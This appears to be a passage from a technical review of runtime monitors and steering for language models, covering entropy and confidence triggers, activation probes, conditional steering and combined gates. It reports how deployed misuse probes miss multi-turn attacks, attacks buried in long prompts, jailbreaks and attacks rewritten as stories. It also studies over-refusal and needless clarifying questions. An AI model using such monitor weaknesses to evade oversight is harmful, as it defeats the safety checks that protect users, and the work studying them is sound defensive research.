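Oh and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, to test three signals that take little compute. They averaged each signal over the agent's whole run and used the average to predict whether the run would succeed. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.47–0.66 for token entropy, 0.47–0.65 for a signal based on the probability of the chosen tokens, and 0.52–0.69 for stated confidence. Semantic entropy would take far more compute here, because the agent would have to repeat many steps several times.

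### Ignorance and multiple acceptable answers

A model can be uncertain because it doesn't know the answer (epistemic uncertainty) or because several answers are acceptable (aleatoric uncertainty). *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses.

Suppose a user asks a model to name a fruit, and the model gives five fruits a probability of 20% each. The user then asks for the birth year of an obscure engineer, and the model gives five years 20% each. If each answer is a single token, the token entropy is 2.32 bits in both cases and the margin is zero. The semantic entropy is also about 2.32 bits, because the five answers differ in meaning. The chance of a fault is 0 for the fruit, because every answer is correct, but at least 80% for the year, because at least four of the five answers are wrong. No threshold on entropy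 can separate the two cases, since their entropy is about the same.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every uncertainty measure it tested gave higher scores when a question had several valid answers, which made correct answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question was ambiguous, the models settled on one interpretation and appeared confident. A monitor based on entropy may therefore interrupt a model that is making a harmless choice, such as which fruit to name, and fail to intervene when the model has misunderstood the question.

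The right intervention also depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the model lacks knowledge, it can look the answer up or pass the question to a stronger model. If the question is ambiguous, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", the model should ask which championship the user means. If several answers are acceptable, the monitor need not intervene. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), the source of the championship example, argues that variation in a model's answers is a misleading measure of ambiguity because it also reflects what the model knows. It proposes examining the question's possible interpretations instead, which can also avoid generating answers when the system will ask for clarification anyway.

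### GUARD: branching when entropy spikes

Problems with a single correct answer avoid some of this difficulty, and much of the work on entropy triggers uses mathematics. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where solutions first go wrong. The researchers split a small reasoning model's solutions to competition problems into paragraphs and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to find the first invalid one. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the solution, and average entropy rose sharply in the paragraph where an error began. The researchers then restarted failed solutions several times from the last valid paragraph, and in more than 20% of cases at least one attempt reached the right answer.

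They used these findings to design GUARD, which works as follows:

1. Record the entropy of each token as the model writes.
2. At the first token after a paragraph break, compare the entropy with that of the text so far. The trigger fires if it exceeds the 90th percentile.
3. When the trigger fires, generate three continuations of 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
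4. Keep the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discard the other two.
5. Stop branching once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit. If the model writes "Wait" after that point, end its reasoning and have it answer.

The threshold is relative, so it adjusts to problems where the model is more uncertain throughout. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

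| Model | Without GUARD | With GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600) | 45.0% (7,300) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000) | 59.8% (6,700) |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600) | 71.3% (7,500) |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For the 7B model, a majority vote over four complete solutions reached only 53.4% and used 21,800 tokens. Some of the benchmarks are small, however. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, and the number that the 7B model solved rose from 10 to 18. Those eight additional problems account for 3.3 points of the model's average gain of 8.5.

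It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty trigger. Without the rule that ends late reasoning (step 5), the 7B model's accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points higher than without GUARD. Branching may still make that rule more effective, but the published tests don't include the rule alone or branching at random paragraph breaks. The threshold does seem to matter, since accuracy was 58.0% with the 85th percentile and 54.8% with the 95th. The 90th percentile did best on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

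Zhu and colleagues say that GUARD intervenes at a small number of transitions, but they don't report a firing rate. Although the threshold is at the 90th percentile, the trigger probably fires at more than 10% of paragraph breaks. It compares the first token of a paragraph with all earlier tokens, and a model probably has more options at the start of a paragraph than in the middle of a word or an equation. Since each intervention adds 200 tokens and branching stops at 8,000, GUARD can intervene at most about 40 times per problem. It probably intervenes at least once in most long solutions, including many that would have been right anyway.

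False alarms may do little harm in GUARD because it keeps the normal continuation as an option. It tries prompts like those Sun and colleagues inserted, but it can discard the result. Removing the normal continuation from the three options lowered the 7B model's score by 5.5 points, more than removing either of the others.

Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy is risky because the model may be most certain of something unhelpful. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) had already used the entropy of a step's first token to decide when to branch. They found that choosing the model's most probable branch could lead to repetition, so they added a score for how much the model's predictions changed between its early and final layers. GUARD also can't help when a model is confidently wrong, because there is no spike in uncertainty to trigger it, as *SPREG*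 (2026) notes about a similar method.

### Acting early or waiting for more evidence

Entropy can be a poor predictor of failure even if it rises on average where errors begin, because it also rises at many points in correct solutions. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, measured how well different signals predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would fail on the GSM8K word problems. The entropy at a single token had an AUROC of 0.531 and the margin had one of 0.474, both close to chance. Sudden changes in these signals predicted failure no better.

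The history of the signals was far more useful. The researchers summarised each solution with 85 numbers, including the average, maximum, variability and trend of entropy and margin. A simple classifier trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.864. Failed solutions tended to show a shrinking margin and increasingly unstable probabilities rather than a single spike.

The classifier performed better with a longer history. Its AUROC was only 0.60 after 16 tokens, but 0.82 after 128. But when the researchers altered a few tokens at different points in a solution, late changes were less likely than early ones to affect the final text. This test counted any change in the text, so it doesn't measure whether an intervention improves the answer.

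Trivedi and colleagues used the classifier to decide when a larger model should help a small one. The small model writes the solution. When the predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold, the larger model adds a short passage and the small model continues from there. With GPT-4o mini as the helper, passages of up to 96 tokens raised Qwen's accuracy from 74.5% to 91.8%. The best fixed schedule, which brought in the larger model at the same point in every solution, reached 86.5%.

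Help from the larger model corrected Qwen's wrong answers on 18.2% of all problems and spoiled its right answers on 1.0%. These figures imply a repair rate of about 71% and a damage rate of about 1.3%. The trigger was not very selective. The system called the larger model an average of 2.18 times per problem. If the default limit of three calls applied, it called for help on at least 73% of the problems, although Qwen alone failed on only about 25%. Therefore, at most about 35% of the flagged problems were ones Qwen would have got wrong. The help was still worthwhile because it did so little damage that the break-even probability, ignoring the cost of the calls, was at most about 3%.

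That overhead can determine whether the system is worth using. When Llama-3.2-1B wrote the solutions with help from GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.8%, and each problem took 7.8 seconds. GPT-4o mini alone was more accurate and faster, reaching 93.8% in 6.8 seconds per problem, although the combined system used 29% fewer tokens from the larger model.

The trade-off between early and late intervention was harder to manage on the more difficult MATH-500 problems, where the classifier's AUROC after 128 tokens was only 0.57–0.59. The learned trigger beat the best fixed schedule by 7.0–13.5 points in three of five pairings of small and large models and trailed it by 4.5–5.5 in the other two. In one of the losing pairings, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o while keeping the same small model and classifier turned a 5.5-point loss into a 7.0-point gain, so a capable helper can compensate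 for a weak trigger. The researchers recommend intervening during a solution only if the AUROC after 128 tokens is at least 0.70.

Waiting matters less if the intervention doesn't build on the existing text. In the Llama experiment, the researchers also let the small model finish and then had GPT-4o mini answer the flagged problems from scratch. Accuracy was 87.8%, about the same as with help along the way. When GPT-4o mini revised the finished solution, accuracy was 59.8%. An operator who can have flagged problems answered from scratch can therefore wait for better evidence, provided the faulty text has no effect in the meantime. If an agent deletes files or sends messages, intervening at the end may be too late.

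### Confident models are harder to redirect

A model also becomes harder to redirect as it grows more confident. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at various points and made it choose a direction, which gave the probability of each move at each point. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

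The researchers then inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. They compared the model's switching rate with the probability it had given to the move it eventually made when nothing was inserted.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

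This probability had a Spearman correlation of −0.42 with susceptibility to the suggestion. (Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) Part of this correlation reflects timing, since confidence tends to rise as the reasoning progresses. After the researchers controlled for position in the reasoning, the correlation was −0.18, which was still statistically significant.

An uncertainty trigger therefore tends to fire when the model is easiest to influence, which helps if the intervention is right and hurts if it is wrong. The inserted sentence gave no reason for the alternative move, yet even very confident models usually followed it. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The test measured the model's choice immediately after the insertion, before it could reason further and reject a bad suggestion.

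### Stated confidence during reasoning

The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence a model states as it works. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether this confidence falls when a model makes an error. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each solution. It had found the exact step 85% of the time on a benchmark of 100 solutions with known errors.

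The models' stated confidence rarely fell when they made an error. Across 2,017 solutions with an error, each model was on average between 95.1% and 99.9% confident at the first wrong step that its work so far was correct. Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.8% for Mistral-7B and none for Phi-4. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.50–0.56.

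Even Llama's occasional drops would make a poor trigger, because they also occurred at 4.1% of comparable steps in correct solutions. If one step in six were a first error, only about 30% of the drops would occur at a first error.

In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. He did the same after sound steps in correct solutions, which caused the damage mentioned earlier for Qwen and Phi-4. The table shows how often the final answer was right and what share of alarms must be true for the low-confidence label to do more good than harm.

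| Model | After a wrong step: 95% label → 10% label | After a sound step: 95% label → 10% label | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

All four models corrected more errors when they saw the low label, even though it didn't identify what was wrong, but they also abandoned some sound reasoning. For Llama, the break-even precision is 56%. Under the assumption above, triggering on Llama's own drops in confidence would achieve only about 30%, so a separate monitor would have to supply the signal.

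An explicit instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50% strengthened both effects in Llama. With the low label, Llama corrected 32.5% of its errors instead of 20.8%, but its success rate after sound steps was 53.4%, compared with 76.2% with the high label. It reconsidered its work in about 92% of cases whether or not there was an error, so the label did not help it judge whether one existed. The instruction was more useful for Qwen, where it lowered the break-even precision from 36% to 28%.

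These results come from fairly small models without extended reasoning, on problems that each model solved only some of the time. More capable models can give informative probabilities in other settings, as in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, but those models assessed a patient's condition, while Theron's had to notice an error in reasoning they had just produced. Theron did not test whether the same models would recognise their errors when reviewing the solution in a separate prompt, or whether token entropy rose at the wrong steps even though stated confidence did not.

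A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to interrupt sound work. Theron calculates that a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of interrupting at least one of the five sound steps before an error at step six. Operators who measure the false-alarm rate on single steps should therefore also measure it over complete solutions.

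## Triggers based on detected features

Uncertainty triggers miss errors a model makes confidently. A feature trigger can catch some of them because it doesn't depend on how confident the model appears.

### Building a feature trigger

To build a trigger that reads activations, developers collect contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a probe or find a direction that separates the two groups. They then use fresh examples to set a threshold. The monitor acts when the score of a new input or token crosses that threshold.

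The threshold needs to be tuned on examples the classifier wasn't trained on, because an activation has thousands of dimensions. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate the examples using only noise. A threshold tuned on the same examples would then look much better than it is.

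Developers can also take directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Basu and colleagues used to find features associated with hazards. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature values, *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Each *d* is a direction the SAE learned during training, and *b* is a constant. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours, so a trigger can fire when one of them becomes active.

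Finding the relevant features still takes contrasting examples. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) searched LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, for features that accompany a decision not to answer. They compared each feature's activity when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and when it correctly gave an answer. They then steered the model with the three features most typical of each case, and steered more strongly when the "Unanswerable" features were already active.

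Steering with SAE features worked only slightly better than steering along ordinary activation directions. On a test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on the two kinds was 38.7% with SAE features, 38.2% with ordinary directions, and 35.2% without steering.

### Conditional activation steering

Much of the later work builds on conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a condition vector to determine whether to steer and a behaviour vector to determine what the steering does.

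For the condition vector, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. At runtime, CAST measures how closely the prompt's activation *h* lines up with the condition vector *c*. It computes the cosine similarity between *h* and the part of *h* that points along *c*, which simplifies to

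similarity = |*h*·*c*| / (|*h*||*c*|)

The similarity is 1 if *h* lies along *c* and 0 if the two are at right angles. In practice, the method also applies a tanh function to the projection, which changes these values. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two kinds of prompt. The harmful prompts may have the lower similarity. In the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the trigger fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

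The behaviour vector comes from separate examples that pair ordinary instructions with either a refusal such as "Sorry I can't" or a compliant opening such as "Sure! Let me". When the condition holds, the software adds this vector to the model's activations for the rest of the answer, and the model tends to refuse.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it.

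| Model | Harmful prompts refused, without → with CAST | Harmless prompts refused, without → with CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the condition, the behaviour vector made the models refuse harmless prompts too. The small rise in mistaken refusals could still matter where harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, CAST would make Hermes 2 Pro refuse about 6 more harmful requests and about 140 more harmless ones in every 10,000 requests.

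The test was also fairly easy. A harmless prompt such as "Name two countries that use the Euro" differs from a request to glorify suicide in topic as well as harmfulness, so a trigger could do well just by recognising topics.

### Scaling and narrowing the intervention

CAST either applies the whole behaviour vector or leaves the model alone. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, adjusts the strength for each token. A probe at each layer estimates the probability *g* that a token's activation belongs to the undesired kind, and the software mixes the original and steered activations accordingly:

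new activation = (1 − *g*) × original + *g* × steered

The researchers train the probe to distinguish undesired examples from a control set of inputs that steering should leave unchanged. The control set can differ from the examples of desired behaviour. For example, if the aim is to make a model refuse certain requests, the desired examples are refusals, but the control set should contain ordinary requests that the model ought to answer. If a layer carries little information about the behaviour, *g* is near 0.5 for every token, so DSAS would steer every token at half strength there unless the operator excludes that layer.

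In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) also choose which dimensions of the activation to change. Their method keeps only the dimensions that reliably distinguish desired from undesired text, which with 700 examples of each means an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. For each token, it then steers a dimension only if that dimension's current value is more likely under the undesired distribution than under the desired one. This token-by-token check produced most of the improvement.

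GAPS works on top of CAST or DSAS. To compare the methods, the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity reached within set limits on capability loss. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability it gave to correct answers on MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen-3 1.7B |
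|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

DSAS did slightly better than CAST on one model and worse on the other, although Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that it did better in their own tests. GAPS improved both methods on both models. Its best result used nearly all of the MMLU allowance. The researchers chose each strength from the same measurements they reported, so the lowest figures may be somewhat optimistic.

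GAPS assumes that desired and undesired text are equally common. If only 1% of text were toxic, a dimension's value would have to be more than 99 times as likely under the toxic distribution as under the non-toxic one for toxicity to be the more probable explanation. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that operators who expect mostly harmless text could lower the assumed share of undesired text, but they have not tested this.

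*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents MARI, a method that decides when to steer a model. Before the model answers, MARI makes a small trial change to the activations at one layer and measures how far the activations in later layers move, a quantity called energy. If the energy exceeds a threshold, MARI applies one of several trained corrections, choosing the one that leaves the model least uncertain. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

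The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and on MMLU, where the model needs no correction for truthfulness.

| Model | TruthfulQA: unmodified / always corrected / gated | MMLU: unmodified / always corrected / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7% / 65.2% / 61.8% | 65.9% / 57.5% / 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.8% / 71.5% / 67.9% | 80.9% / 74.5% / 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% / 82.1% / 81.9% | 83.5% / 76.2% / 84.2% |

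The gate lowers the TruthfulQA score by at most 3.6 points and avoids a loss of 6 to 8 points on MMLU. Yu and colleagues also kept the threshold fixed and tested the system on the GSM8K word problems, which are unlike the calibration data. Accuracy was unchanged or fell by up to 2.9 points, depending on how strict the threshold was.

### Comparing a gate with random choice

A gate can reduce damage just by intervening less often. To find out whether it also picks the right cases, researchers need to compare it with a random gate that has the same firing rate. Let *f* be the firing rate and *u* the change in outcome when the monitor intervenes on a case. Then

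gain from the gate = *f* × (average *u* over flagged cases)

expected gain from a random gate = *f* × (average *u* over all cases)

The difference measures how much the gate's choice of cases helps. If intervening in every case does harm, even a gate that picks cases at random will look better than no gate.

Sun and colleagues' gate fired on 12.3% of the problems. When they inserted "Wait, let me double check", accuracy fell by 30.5 points without the gate and by 0.68 points with it. A random gate that fired equally often would have lowered accuracy by about 3.8 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from intervening less often, and the choice of problems accounted for about 3.1 points.

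By this standard, MARI's gate clearly distinguishes TruthfulQA from MMLU. On Llama-3-8B it keeps 91% of the gain on TruthfulQA and removes all of the loss on MMLU, whereas a random gate would shrink both by the same proportion. But this doesn't show whether the gate can identify which TruthfulQA questions the model would get wrong.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran the random control directly. His method shortens a model's reasoning by changing the activations at paragraph breaks to steer the model away from checking its own work. On MATH-500, this saved 31% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because some of the checks were useful.

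Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether the model was about to start a check that would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. When it fired, the software stopped steering at that break and the next three. The control stopped steering for blocks of the same length that began at random. Both versions ran on 400 hard mathematics questions, with four attempts at each.

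| | Random skipping | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph breaks without steering | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy | 87.75% | 86.75% |
| Tokens saved | 29.5% | 20.1% |
| Useful checks kept per solution | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Redundant checks kept per solution | 2.91 | 7.60 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6 points), but the gate clearly saved fewer tokens than random skipping. It kept twice as many useful checks, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones.

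The rarity of useful checks explains much of this failure. Only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came just before one. On ordinary solutions, the probe fired at 10% of breaks and caught 37% of the useful checks, so only about one alarm in 50 was correct. Each alarm also let a whole run of checks through, most of them redundant. Changing the steering direction didn't help either. A direction built only from redundant checks was almost identical to one built from useful checks (cosine similarity of at least 0.98).

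A gate performed much better in an experiment in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026). A small agent received a list of three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and could either act or ask a clarifying question. Qwen2.5-3B asked for clarification on 84% of requests that were already clear. A rule that imitated a human supervisor labelled these mistakes, and human annotators who checked its labels almost always agreed.

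The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to detect whether the agent was about to ask a question. The software intervened only when the request appeared clear and a question was coming, steering the agent towards acting instead. In three runs of 200 scenarios, this cut failures from 86–95 to 16–24 and removed only 2–4 of about 93 necessary questions. Necessary and unnecessary questions were about equally common, so a gate that suppressed as many questions at random would probably have removed around 35 necessary ones.

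The researchers also kept the gate fixed and changed the steering direction. On Qwen, the alternative directions had almost no effect. On Gemma 2 2B, a direction that captured only the difference between instructions to always ask and never ask cut the supervisor's simulated workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from the agent's mistakes. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that selectivity comes from the gate, while the best steering direction depends on the model.

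The ambiguity direction worked as a trigger but not for steering. Moving the activations along it changed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma.

### When a feature only marks a topic

The training examples may explain part of this success. Zavattari and colleagues built their scenarios in pairs with identical instructions, and only the list of items made one request clear and the other ambiguous, so a probe couldn't separate them by topic or by the wording of the request. In most training sets, the faulty and good examples also differ in topic or style, and a probe may learn that difference instead. A probe that has learned the topic fires whenever it comes up, even when the model handles it well.

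Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests concern drug doses, and the model gets 20 of these wrong and everything else right. A detector that only recognises the topic catches all 20 faults and raises 180 false alarms. Its AUROC for detecting faults is 0.99 across all requests but 0.5 among the dose questions, because it doesn't distinguish right doses from wrong ones. Only 10% of its alarms are true, so an intervention with a break-even probability above 0.10 does more harm than good. The triage probe of Basu and colleagues had a similar limitation, since it detected dangerous messages rather than wrong answers.

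How well CAST works also seems to depend on the topic. Lee and colleagues reversed its condition so that a model would answer requests on only one topic and refuse the rest. This worked better when the permitted topic was hate speech, which differs sharply from the other topics, than when it was legal opinions.

SAE features don't necessarily solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, Zavattari and colleagues found ten features that together detected needless questions almost perfectly. But the 50 features most closely tied to the mistake and the 50 most closely tied to the style of asking had 19 in common, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Adjusting the features tied only to the mistake changed none of 78 decisions.

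### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind has drawn on its probe research to deploy probes in Gemini, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also includes a probe. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the Gemini probes recognised requests for help with cyberattacks when the inputs differed from the training data. Some of the harmless test requests, such as one to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, were designed to resemble harmful ones.

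The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the improved probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
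| Harmless security conversations over several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts* | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in very long prompts* | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks* | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories* | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

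\* The probes' training data contained no inputs of this kind.

All three classifiers raised false alarms far more often on harmless security requests than on ordinary coding, so reading text instead of activations doesn't remove the topic problem. The percentages for harmless conversations are imprecise. They fit a test set of only 61 conversations, in which case the selected probe raised 7 false alarms and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised 12.

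The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the harmless text diluted the attack. A 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because the probe has more chances to fire by mistake. A simpler probe that took the highest moving average of a linear score missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but it fired on 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75.4% of harmless security conversations.

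Training another type of probe on long prompts also helped. It cut the share of long-prompt attacks the probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe came close to that miss rate without any long training examples. Although the probes were trained on conversations that gradually turned into attacks, the selected probe still missed about a quarter of them. It missed an even larger share of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

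The features that Hasanov and colleagues found in LLaVA also worked better for some kinds of unanswerable question than others. The researchers tested pairs of questions, one answerable and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered the first and declined the second. When the unanswerable question didn't fit the image, steering with these features raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, compared with 54.9% for the best uncertainty method. When the question fitted the image but the correct option was missing, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, while the best uncertainty methods reached 41.3%.

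The data used to find the features included questions with the correct option removed. But the researchers kept only the unanswerable examples that the model had already declined to answer, which may have left few of these questions. They suggest that when the correct option is missing, the image and question still point to a definite answer, so the model has to check the options rather than notice a mismatch.

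## Requiring two signals before acting

Uncertainty triggers and feature triggers miss different faults and raise different false alarms, so a monitor may do better with both. It can combine two signals in four main ways:

- **Both must fire.** This is a conjunctive gate, like the one that Zavattari and colleagues built from two probes to prevent needless questions.
- **Either may fire.** The monitor acts if at least one signal crosses its threshold.
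- **Weighted sum.** The monitor multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a single threshold. A strong reading on one signal can make up for a weak reading on the other.
- **Moving threshold.** One signal changes how high the other must be. For instance, the monitor may accept weaker evidence of a fault when the model is unsure.

One signal can also supply both conditions. *SPREG*, which monitors a model's reasoning, intervenes only if a token's entropy is at least 2.0 and exceeds the recent average by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The fixed minimum prevents small fluctuations from triggering an intervention while the model is confident.

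A gate that requires two signals can also be gradual. *SHIFT* (2026) describes one for image generators. The gate weakens the steering when the prompt has little to do with the target concept or when a classifier finds little of that concept in the activations. If either signal is close to zero, the steering vanishes.

### Error rates of combined gates

Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the shares of faulty outputs that two triggers catch, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-alarm rates. Suppose the triggers fire independently among faulty outputs, and also among good ones. A gate that requires both triggers then fires on a share *t*₁*t*₂ of faulty outputs and *f*₁*f*₂ of good ones. A gate that requires only one doesn't fire on a share (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂) of faulty outputs and (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) of good ones.

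| Gate | Share of faults caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must fire | *t*₁*t*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ |
| Either may fire | 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂) | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 outputs are faulty. The uncertainty trigger catches 80% of the faults with a 10% false-alarm rate, and the feature trigger catches 70% with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Gate | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
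|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty trigger only | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Feature trigger only | 140 | 490 | 22% |
| Both must fire | 112 | 49 | 70% |
| Either may fire | 188 | 1,421 | 12% |

Requiring both triggers removes 90% of the feature trigger's false alarms but also 20% of the faults it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the intervention's break-even probability. When only the uncertainty trigger fires, 4.9% of the outputs are faulty, and when only the feature trigger fires, 6.0% are. Requiring both is therefore the best of the four gates if the intervention breaks even between 6% and 70%. Acting on either trigger is best only if the intervention does so little damage that it breaks even below 4.9%.

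### Correlated errors

Two triggers often fail on the same cases. An unusual but harmless request, for example, may make the model unsure and also resemble the examples a probe learned to flag. If *ρ* is the correlation between the triggers among good outputs, both fire on a share of

*f*₁*f*₂ + *ρ*√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

of them. The same formula gives the share of faults that both catch, with *t* in place of *f*. With a correlation of 0.3 in both groups, the conjunctive gate in the example raises 241 false alarms instead of 49. It also catches slightly more faults, 123 instead of 112, but its precision falls from 70% to 34%. In the worst case, the uncertainty trigger fires on every good output that the feature trigger flags. The conjunctive gate then raises all 490 of the feature trigger's false alarms, and the second condition only loses faults.

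*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each go wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong 0.25% of the time. With the correlation found in the data, the figure is 1.67%, or 6.7 times as high. The chance that at least one goes wrong falls only from 9.75% to 8.33%. An operator who multiplies two signals' false-alarm rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often a gate that requires both will fire by mistake.

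Requiring both signals had almost no benefit in an experiment from *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because the signals were correlated. The signals were two kinds of uncertainty in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that answers questions about images. "Conflict" is high when the model's internal features both support and contradict its output, and "ignorance" is high when they provide little evidence. The false-alarm rates in the table are inferred from the published accuracy, which implies that about 82% of the answers were hallucinations.

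| Gate | Hallucinations caught | Precision | False-alarm rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict only | 88.5% | 92.9% | 31% |
| Ignorance only | 90.6% | 92.1% | 35% |
| Both must fire | 86.6% | 92.9% | 30% |
| Either may fire | 92.4% | 92.2% | 36% |

Requiring both high conflict and high ignorance caught fewer hallucinations without improving precision, because nearly every good answer with high conflict also had high ignorance. If the two triggers had been independent, the combined gate would have had a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Both signals come from the same features of the same model, which probably explains much of the overlap.

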